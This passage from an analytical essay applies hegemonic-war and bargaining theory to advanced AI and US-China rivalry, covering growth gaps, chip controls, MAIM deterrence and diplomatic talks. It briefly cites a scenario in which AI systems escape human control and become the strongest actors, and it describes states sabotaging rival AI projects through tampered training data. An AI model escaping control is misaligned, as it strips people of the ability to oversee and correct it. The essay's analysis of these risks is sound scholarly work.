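| 6 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 62.9% | 39.8% | 23.1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 4.66 | 79.3% | 50.2% | 29.1 |

The gap at parity is about 15 points, up from 8. The challenger reaches half the prestige about six and a half years after parity, which is sooner than in the slow version. But by then it has nearly four times the leader's power, compared with about 1.5 times in the slow version.

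The 25 per cent is an assumption, and forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary enormously. *Forecasts of AI growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of what AI might add to annual growth, including 0.2 percentage points in an International Monetary Fund paper, 0.4 to 1.3 in an OECD paper, and 30 in a model by the research group Epoch AI. People inside the AI industry tend towards the high end. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year. If AI added 1.3 points to the challenger's growth and nothing to the leader's, parity would come after about 14 years with a gap of 9 points. At 15 per cent a year, parity would come in under six years with a gap of 13 points.

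The difference between the two states' growth rates matters more than how fast either one grows. If AI made both economies grow by 25 per cent a year, their shares of power would not change. Anyone who argues that fast growth would open a gap therefore has to explain why one state would benefit much more than the others.

Tom Davidson offers one in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history economies have grown at roughly steady rates, and two countries with the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks advanced AI could end this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which are extra labour, and the extra labour would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the formula

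Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start and k sets the pace. At any moment the growth rate is k times the current size. Take k as 0.02 and let one country start at 1.0 and another at 0.5. The larger one begins by growing at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent. After 40 years their sizes are 5 and 0.83, and after 45 years they are 10 and 0.91. A lead of two to one has become eleven to one, though both follow the same formula. (The formula gives an infinite economy in year 50, so it can only describe a period before some limit sets in.)

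In Davidson's formula the leader keeps pulling further ahead, whereas Gilpin thought latecomers tended to catch up because they could copy what the leader had worked out for itself.

One objection Davidson raises to his own argument is that a large country that stopped trading with the others would be competing with their combined economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and a bloc of everyone else would outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output before it can do without the rest. Davidson thinks an AI leader might pass that threshold, since by his figures Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share cannot rise eightfold from a quarter, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, the share would reach about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce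 more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might mean reinventing, for example, the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Davidson regards this as a temporary setback that an ambitious government might accept. He takes copying more seriously. When the American company OpenAI announced its o1 model with a chart of how performance rose with computing time, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 copied American training techniques and improved on them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad. If they sold to German manufacturers, for example, the new machines would be in Germany.

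He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading, which would reduce its own companies' sales. He finds this most plausible for an American-led bloc that extends existing controls on chip exports. He deliberately leaves out military intervention by the countries falling behind, which is the subject of hegemonic war theory.

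In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that copying will get harder because, once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the important secrets and be able to leak or sell them. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But the nation would still have to sell its products to earn money, and a rival could take a robot apart to learn how it works.

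### Two kinds of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is mainly concerned with how a technology spreads through a single economy, rather than how countries copy it from one another. In a 2024 book he argues that great powers rise by using a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across most of their industries, and that who invented it matters much less. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review the book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which includes a reply from Ding.

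In Ding's history, economic leadership went to the country that spread new technology most widely through its economy, even when another country dominated the leading industry. Germany's chemists were celebrated for their breakthroughs in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by applying basic chemical processes across many industries. American manufacturers also spread machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, and the expected change of economic leadership never came. Ding gives much of the credit to schools and universities that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. He says new technologies raise productivity only after a long delay. Drezner points out that the process behind a change of leadership would then begin decades before the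 change itself, which is little help to a government that wants to prevent one.

If AI follows this pattern, the 3.4-year run is unrealistic. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, argues similarly that inventions become useful only after people have built products around them and reorganised their work. Factory owners took decades to get much out of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan also cites a 2024 estimate that generative AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. People have used AI a good deal more since then, so the history of delay supports his case better than the estimate does.

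*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen briefly ask Ding whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers, so that its own replication drives its spread. This may be the crucial question. A steam engine could not train the engineers who installed it, but an AI system able to do most skilled work could presumably redesign a company's procedures, write its software and teach its staff. The delay Ding describes comes largely from a shortage of people with the right skills. Such a system would relieve that shortage, but it would not supply planning permission, new power stations or the consent of managers who stand to lose their jobs.

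A large gap between power and prestige needs quick adoption inside one country and slow copying by its rivals. If adoption at home is slow, no state grows at 25 per cent, and opinion has time to follow power. If rivals copy quickly, they grow too. The two conditions are hard to combine, because foreigners can easily get hold of a technology that every firm in a country uses. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) concludes from the book that no single country can monopolise a general-purpose technology.

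### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead in AI models is short. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that openly released models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise think other governments can match the best models within months, because the core techniques are well known (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Knight First Amendment Institute).

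The faster economies grow, the larger the gap a four-month lead creates. If the follower traces the same path four months later, the leader's economy is 1 per cent larger when economies grow by 3 per cent a year, 26 per cent larger when they double every year, and 16 times as large when they double every month, which Davidson thinks is physically possible in the long run. So people who agree on how far China lags can still disagree about whether the lag matters, because they expect different growth rates.

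Chips are a stronger American advantage. In Epoch AI's incomplete count of large AI supercomputers in early 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15 per cent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it relies on others to do this because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines to make them come from the Netherlands. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) stress that chip controls need allied cooperation. They also leave open whether a lead in technology brings a lasting advantage, since a fast follower might get most of the benefit.

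On adoption, Ding finds the United States "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI". He thinks counts of patents, scientific papers and research spending overstate China's strength, because it trails in software engineering and in business use of AI. David Kang, another reviewer, answers that China has four times as many people and so needs only a quarter of American output per person to catch up. Ding replies that efficiency matters as well as size, and that China's economy is about 65 per cent as large as America's, less than the 71 per cent Japan reached in the 1990s. Advanced AI would weaken both arguments. If machines did most skilled work, a country's effective workforce would depend heavily on its chips and electricity, and a large population would matter less than Kang supposes.

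None of these comparisons measures national power. A model's score on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, or its place on a general index of capabilities, shows what the model can do in a test, but not how many copies a country can run or whether its army and factories use them.

### If AI strengthens the leader

Most of this evidence favours the state that already leads. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's name for the period when industrial Europe pulled away from China. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, says that poorer countries have been catching up for 25 years and that AI will now bring a new wave of American growth. An administration that promises to win the AI race has an interest in saying so.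 Still, *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) also finds that work in richer countries is more exposed to the latest AI. Anthropic (2025) found that people in richer countries use its Claude models more. Canada used Claude 2.9 times as much as its population would suggest, and India 0.27 times as much. Anthropic suggests that AI could reverse poorer countries' recent gains on richer ones. But it does not offer Claude in China, so its figures don't cover the most important challenger.

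Countries can continue to diverge for a very long time after a technological revolution. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, British income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times now. But the United States and Germany, which unlike Mali were candidates to lead the system, both overtook Britain in manufacturing.

An AI boom in the United States would get more out of the resources the country already has, which Gilpin thought was the best kind of renewal for a leading state in difficulty. It might pay for the armed forces and alliances that would become unaffordable under his fourth assumption. The challenger's rise would then stall, and the gap the theory predicts would come later or not at all.

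A different gap could open in its place. Suppose that in the lag example the leader grows by 25 per cent a year and the challenger by 6. After ten years the leader has 91 per cent of their combined power but only 77 per cent of the prestige. Other governments underrate the leader by about 15 points, and the rules give the challenger more than its power would secure, so the leader has the motive to revise them. The quarrel over IMF quotas would be quite different if China's share of world output fell back towards its quota while America's rose sharply.

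Pavel and colleagues describe this outcome in their scenario "The New '90s", in which American companies and the government build advanced AI together and everyone else falls more than a year behind. It is one of eight scenarios they wrote with help from 26 expert interviews and chose for their importance rather than their likelihood. In another, both countries develop roughly equal AI and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. In a third, AI favours authoritarian government because rulers can use it to watch the population and to get the honest advice that frightened officials withhold.

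*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) suggests how the United States could lose its lead to China. In its simulation, the United States stays ahead as long as AI helps human workers. Once AI agents produce things independently, growth depends on how many agents a country has and how capable they are. China then gains ground quickly because the model assumes that Chinese agents multiply and improve fast. But agents run on chips, so the result depends on the assumption that China can get enough of them.

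### Strength that rivals cannot see

Fast growth is hard to hide because it shows up in trade, electricity use and construction, but a powerful AI model can sit in a guarded data centre with no outward sign. A company may also keep a model from the public for safety reasons. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. If the announcement of o1 did help others to copy it, the next developer also has a competitive reason to say less.

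A secret AI capability comes closer than fast growth to the gap between power and prestige in its strict sense. Rational governments should correct a reputation that is out of date, but they cannot do so when the facts are secret. Suppose a challenger has a 0.45 chance of winning a war because of an AI system that the dominant state does not know about, while the dominant state still puts the chance at 0.2. War would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize. The challenger will accept no less than 0.35 of the prize and the dominant state will give up no more than 0.3, so no division satisfies both.

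The challenger could try to close the gap by showing its power, but some AI capabilities lose their value when others see them. A state that proves it can break into a power grid shows the owner where to look for the flaw. Japan had the same problem in 1904, when explaining its plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

Rivals can also overestimate one another. Pavel and colleagues suggest that beliefs about the strategic value of AI could drive a conflict even if the AI itself is less useful than governments think. In their scenario of a treaty that limits AI, each government watches the other for unexplained scientific breakthroughs or sudden growth, but can never be sure what the other is doing. A weak state might encourage such suspicions to look strong. Its prestige would then exceed its power, the reverse of the lag that Gilpin described, and this may be just as dangerous when a rival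 challenges it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays that consider whether this ambiguous period before advanced AI exists is riskier than the race itself.

A state can hide only so much. If its rivals are only months behind, their own laboratories give them a fair idea of what is possible. A secret model also adds to national power only when the state uses it, and the longer the state uses it to design weapons or run factories, the more others can notice. Hidden capability seems most dangerous where a small team could use it quickly, as in an attack on computer networks.

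### Cheaper coercion

AI may let a state get its way more easily without making it richer or better armed on paper. In "The New '90s", Pavel and colleagues assume that AI favours attack, because it is much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's economic effects to be slow, but concede that attackers do not have to wait for them. A hacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a company may need years to reorganise around it. The usual reassurance that AI will spread slowly is therefore much weaker for coercion than for growth.

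They doubt that the advantage will last. For years, programs that anyone can download have been better than any human at finding software flaws. Defenders benefited more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have full access to the systems they are testing. But during the transition, teenagers with early tools brought down some of the largest websites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

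Reducing the losses from war gives a challenger reason to demand more only if its share of the prize is smaller than its chance of winning. Suppose a challenger has a 0.3 chance of winning and holds 0.2 of the prize. If its losses from war would equal 0.1 of the prize, it expects a net 0.2 from fighting and has no reason to start. If AI-controlled weapons cut those losses to 0.02, it expects 0.28 and will demand more, even though neither its odds nor its reputation has changed. A challenger that already held 0.3 would still have nothing to gain, however small the losses. AI of this kind would therefore make existing mismatches dangerous where the expected losses from fighting had kept them harmless, as with those that have built up under the nuclear peace.

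Nuclear deterrence is the largest of those costs, and Pavel and colleagues note that experts have worried for years about what AI will do to it. The fear is that better sensors and faster analysis could find the submarines and mobile missiles a country relies on to strike back. Suppose that a state holds 0.2 of the prize, that a successful first strike would give it everything, and that a failed one would cost it 2 and win it nothing. If x is the chance of success, the strike looks worthwhile when

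x − 2 × (1 − x) > 0.2

which means when x is above 0.73. If failure would cost 50 times the prize, which is closer to what losing one's cities would mean, x has to exceed 0.98. Few commanders would believe such a number about a plan nobody can rehearse. The other side can also add decoys, hide more missiles and use AI for its own defence. So AI would have to improve one side's offence a very great deal to make a nuclear attack rational, although it could frighten a government into putting its forces on a hair trigger well before that.

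### Power held by firms

In the United States, private companies build the most advanced AI, mostly for profit. If these companies gained the kind of power states now hold, Gilpin would call it systems change, because the system would contain a new kind of actor. His theory explains little about how a state would bargain with or fight a company.

Davidson considers how far this could go in an appendix to his Forethought essay. A company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before its rivals did and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then need more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories that could build copies of themselves, nine doublings would take it to $512 trillion. If competitors would catch up in nine months, the machines would have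 to double every month. Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so the same growth would take nine years. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible if AI first improved itself very rapidly. He calls the outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible", and says the government would have to stand aside for it to happen.

That last condition is hard to believe. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that the US government has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that a president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. An AI company also needs land, electricity and courts that enforce its contracts, and it has no army to protect its data centres.

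A company can have great influence without replacing the state. In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that AI companies are concentrating power on an unprecedented scale, and that talk of an arms race with China helps them win government favours and avoid scrutiny. If she is right, the companies gain by working through the state. Their influence would change American politics, and perhaps American foreign policy, but states would still be the actors in the international system.

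Pavel and colleagues describe two more radical possibilities. In one, advanced AI becomes cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and political extremists, and governments everywhere lose power to them. In the other, AI systems escape human control and become the strongest actors. Both would be systems change, and asking which state was overtaking another would not help much in either case.

The usual measures of prestige would miss such a shift, because governments send embassies to one another, not to companies. One small exception is Denmark, which in 2017 appointed an ambassador to the technology industry, with an office in Silicon Valley. The gap could also open inside a country, if officials did not know what the companies they regulate had built.

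The nearest precedent is the English East India Company, a trading firm that ruled much of India and in the early nineteenth century had an army of more than 200,000 men. It made war and signed treaties with Indian rulers, but under a royal charter that Parliament kept renewing on stricter terms. After the rebellion of 1857, the British government took over its territories and army.

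## Who would act to close a gap opened by AI

A state that expects to lose ground has the stronger reason to act, whether or not it leads today. That state would be the challenger if advanced AI strengthens the dominant state, and the dominant state if AI strengthens the challenger, which is Gilpin's classic case. If a company pulls ahead of every government, its own government will probably notice first and be best placed to respond. The present is closest to the first case, because the United States leads in chips and by a few months in models, but much of American policy aims to prevent AI from strengthening the challenger.

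### Speed and finality

In the bargaining account, a state weighs an expected rise in its rival's strength against the losses from fighting now. The earlier example gave the new balance of power only one period in which to matter. Suppose instead that it decides the division of the prize for n later periods, and that a war now would settle the division for just as long. A state that expects to lose ground then attacks if

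n × (p2 − p1) − p1 > d + r

As before, p1 and p2 are the rival's chances of winning a war now and in the next period, and d + r is the combined losses from fighting. When n = 1, this reduces to the earlier condition. In the table, d + r stays at 0.2.

| Rival's chance now | Rival's chance next period | Later periods decided | Left side | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.15 | No |
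| 0.10 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 4 | −0.20 | No |

When the new balance lasts four periods, a 25-point jump in the rival's strength leads to an attack and a 5-point rise does not, whether the rival starts at 0.1 or 0.4. The size of the current lead affects how strong the temptation to attack is, but it does not change the decision in these cases. The decision depends on how far the rival's strength jumps before the two sides can renegotiate and on how long the new balance lasts.

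Nuclear weapons raise the threshold greatly. If each side would lose 2 in a war, as in the earlier nuclear example, the combined losses are 4 and no row comes close. But a leader who expected the rival's chance to jump from 0.05 to 0.95 and stay there for five periods would get 4.45 on the left side, which exceeds 4. Deterrence held in the earlier example because the prize was worth less than the damage, but a leader who thinks the loser will lose everything for good values the prize much more.

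Some leaders already talk as if AI had this kind of finality. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Officials in Beijing can hear this too, though a remark at a press conference is weak evidence of what a government would risk.

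Beliefs are also central to RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI, summarises their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. RAND's summary of the study, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, adds that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

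So leaders must see the danger as both large and close. According to Levy's work on preventive war, they must also think they can win now with acceptable losses and, as noted above, expect the change to last. A leader who doubts any one of these has a reason to wait. Import AI points out that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. There is a good case for keeping leaders informed, but telling them how much AI could change may spread the belief that makes an attack attractive.

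### If the dominant state leads in AI

A dominant state that AI has made much stronger would have a motive to revise the rules, as the United States did in 1971. The challenger would expect worse terms from each revision and might fear that it could never catch up. In Gilpin's terms, the challenger would now be the declining state, so it, rather than the dominant state, would have the motive for preventive action.

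In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the lagging state to turn to sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and distinguish two kinds of military advantage it might bring. One would let a state subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. The other, a "strategic monopoly", would overturn nuclear deterrence, perhaps by locating every nuclear submarine.

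They argue that no great power would wait for a rival to achieve this. It would first spy on the rival's AI project. It could then secretly sabotage the project, by having insiders tamper with the training data or by hacking the training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems of data centres or the power plants that supply them. The next steps would be missile strikes on data centres, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Because each government knows that others can do this, none should dare to seek a monopoly. The three authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

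They also call it the default, meaning that it needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation. Their main reason is that AI projects are easier to damage than to protect. They estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

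IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims: that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence; that, if so, China will sabotage the American project; and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war. Each claim depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all three would be only about 34 per cent.

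Critics doubt several links in this chain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability requires each government to have enough visibility into its rival's work and enough ability to sabotage it. It cites as precedents Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so those cases are a poor guide to what would happen if China or the United States sabotaged the other.

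The threat must also come in time. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that take over AI research and fit ten years of progress into one. At that pace, a month-old intelligence report would be as out of date as a ten-month-old report is today. The lagging state would have the most reason to act in this scenario, but it could have very little time to find out what was happening and decide what to do.

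Credibility is the hardest problem for deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks much less effective. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper still considers deterrence better than a race in one respect, because it slows both sides down.

The risk of escalation also limits what a rational government would try. Suppose that sabotage delays a 25-point rise in the rival's strength by one period. The saboteur keeps the old terms for that period, which is worth about 0.25 to it. If nuclear war would mean a loss of 2, the sabotage is worthwhile only when the chance of causing such a war is below one in eight. A cyberattack that looks like a software fault might meet that standard, but a missile strike on a nuclear power might not. If the saboteur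 instead feared that the rival's strength would jump from 0.05 to 0.95, it would accept a risk of up to 45 per cent. A government that expects a rival's lead to be decisive and permanent would therefore accept more risk to prevent it, which makes its threat of sabotage more credible and the standoff more dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this. They want each side to set out its ladder of escalation in advance, so that the other does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to develop better cyberweapons, so that missiles are unnecessary, and to build data centres away from cities. A government could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and an AI system might check a rival's code on site and report only whether the code breaks the rules. They say they are not advocating attacks.

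These proposals are sensible, but most have not yet been put in place. If deterrence needs them, China and the United States are not yet in the stable standoff that the three authors call the default. The authors can reply that nuclear deterrence also needed deliberate upkeep, and they cite the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But a nuclear attack is obvious once it begins, whereas a government would have to judge from spying and guesswork whether an AI research project had gone too far.

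Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mueller and Mazarr have since proposed other approaches. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr shares the worry that a great power in fear of subjugation might start a preventive war, but he would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would have the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during AI's development, whatever course it takes, rather than on winning the race or restricting its pace. A country that can absorb a shock has less to fear from a rival's sudden lead, so resilience would lower p2 in the bargaining model.

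Sabotage alone would fall well short of Gilpin's criteria for a hegemonic war, because it would involve only two states using limited means. The stakes, however, would already be those of a hegemonic war, since a state that attacks to prevent a strategic monopoly is fighting over who will govern the system. In most of Gilpin's cases, a quarrel over something small grew into a contest for leadership. A fight over superintelligence would begin as a contest for leadership, so it would need only more participants and less limited means to become a hegemonic war. This could happen quickly if the United States answered an attack on its data centres with force and its allies joined in.

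### If the challenger leads in AI

If China were about to pull ahead, the United States would still be in the lead and would have the most to lose from waiting. To show how strong the temptation to strike first can be, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States, then the leading state, attacked neither country and let both acquire the bomb, even though it could have struck with far less risk than it would face today.

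A government that will not attack its rival can still try to slow it down. Existing American controls on chip sales still allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to restrict this kind of remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

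The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner begins renting them to such customers. Exporters now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think chips may reach China through them.

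This goes beyond earlier controls, which applied to goods. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that computing services fell outside its rules. WilmerHale also reads the unusual statement about who wrote the rule as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

Such controls are meant to turn the table's 25-point jump into a 5-point rise. If they work, they protect the American lead and weaken the American motive for a preventive war. It is unclear how well they work. Washington allows licensed sales of the H200, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that few Chinese orders have come in, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes to China's efforts to develop competing chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military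 AI* reports that he thinks those efforts are probably many years behind. Trump has acknowledged that China will make its own chips if America does not sell it any.

Controls that keep China from catching up may reassure Washington, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that their inferiority will be permanent. China can also retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the rule. China had also only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The American embargoes before Pearl Harbor are a loose parallel, since China can make chips and Japan could not make oil, but they show how a measure short of war can make a rival think it has less time.

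Sharing would address the challenger's fear more directly. Fearon's idea of reassuring a rival by giving away sources of strength suits AI better than it suits an educated population, because AI is easier to transfer. Handing over a copy of a model would be the more convincing promise, because the government could never take it back. Renting out computing power would be safer for the government, because it could cut off access at any time. The November rule restricts rentals, the form of sharing that would be least risky for the United States.

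If the United States did attack Chinese data centres, the dominant state and the challenger would be fighting directly over who would lead. The conflict might stay limited if China did not retaliate, as Iraq did not after Israel bombed its reactor. But unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons and large conventional forces within reach of Taiwan and American allies. A war that drew in Taiwan and Japan could soon involve most of the major powers, with only fear of nuclear retaliation limiting the means they used, and it would then meet all of Gilpin's criteria for a hegemonic war.

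### If a company leads in AI

A company with the best AI threatens its own government's authority first, since that government taxes, regulates and depends on it. American officials do not yet describe the leading companies as this kind of threat. Frudd reports that Bessent told CNBC the country's best defence was for its laboratories to stay at the frontier. The government therefore wants these companies to be powerful, provided it can direct how they use that power.

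The US government is already limiting where companies can build data centres. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build them outside the United States. The government can inspect, regulate or seize a data centre on US soil. Some politicians want to go much further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Wang, who had written that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a machine a thousand times more capable than they are.

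The US government could also take over the development of advanced AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that uses the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a guarded compound in the desert. They think that satellites would easily spot the compound and that China would not wait for the project to succeed. Many of the best researchers are Chinese citizens, so the project would have to exclude them or risk espionage.

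If they are right, a government that takes over a company to make itself safer may alarm its rivals, who could tolerate a commercial product but not a national bid for supremacy. Leaving the company alone is also dangerous, because a foreign government that saw a private laboratory making a breakthrough could not be sure that Washington controlled it, and might not believe an American promise about how the technology would be used. The US government would then have a commitment problem even if its intentions were peaceful. Licensing and outside inspection might avoid both dangers better than a takeover, since other governments could watch the rules being applied.

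In Gilpin's terms, a struggle between a government and a company would be comparable to a revolution or civil war, not a hegemonic war, because it would be over who rules inside one country. It would become international if a rival state treated the company's project as the government's and attacked it. That would be the first case again, in which the dominant state is ahead and the challenger tries to stop it.

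### Adjustment or postponement

China and the United States have also begun to talk about AI. Their teams discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The next exchange was to take place "by November" according to the White House, or "in November" according to the Chinese text.

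ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The remote-access rule took effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

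Bessent said after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. In Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". VOA reports that no written statement included the military agreement, and TechRadar reports that neither government had explained how the agreement would be monitored. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ.

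The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first session of the dialogue in September, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, says the two sides confirmed the next one for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described that session as due that month. Abiri thought the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. It remains unconfirmed whether the session took place on the 27th.

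All this looks much more like postponement than adjustment. The chip controls change a rule to preserve the existing distribution of power rather than to adapt to a new one. The dialogue may help each government understand an accident or a warning, which matters if the danger comes from hidden information. It does not yet address the commitment problem, because neither government has promised anything about how it would use a decisive lead.

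One small part of it does resemble adjustment. By holding a regular dialogue with China on the most important new technology, the United States treats China as its main counterpart, which raises China's rank. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson calls the talks integral to "strategic stability" but says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

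Postponement can still be worthwhile, because a slower shift is less likely to provoke a preventive attack and gives both sides time to learn whether AI will be as decisive as they fear. The delay is useful only if they use it to negotiate an agreement that would bind whichever side came out ahead, with inspections strict enough for the other side to trust it. Such an agreement should be easiest to reach while neither side knows who will win. But Trump told Fox News after the summit that America was leading "by a lot", and a government that believes this has little reason to accept limits on itself. Carr found the same difficulty with concessions to Germany in the 1930s.
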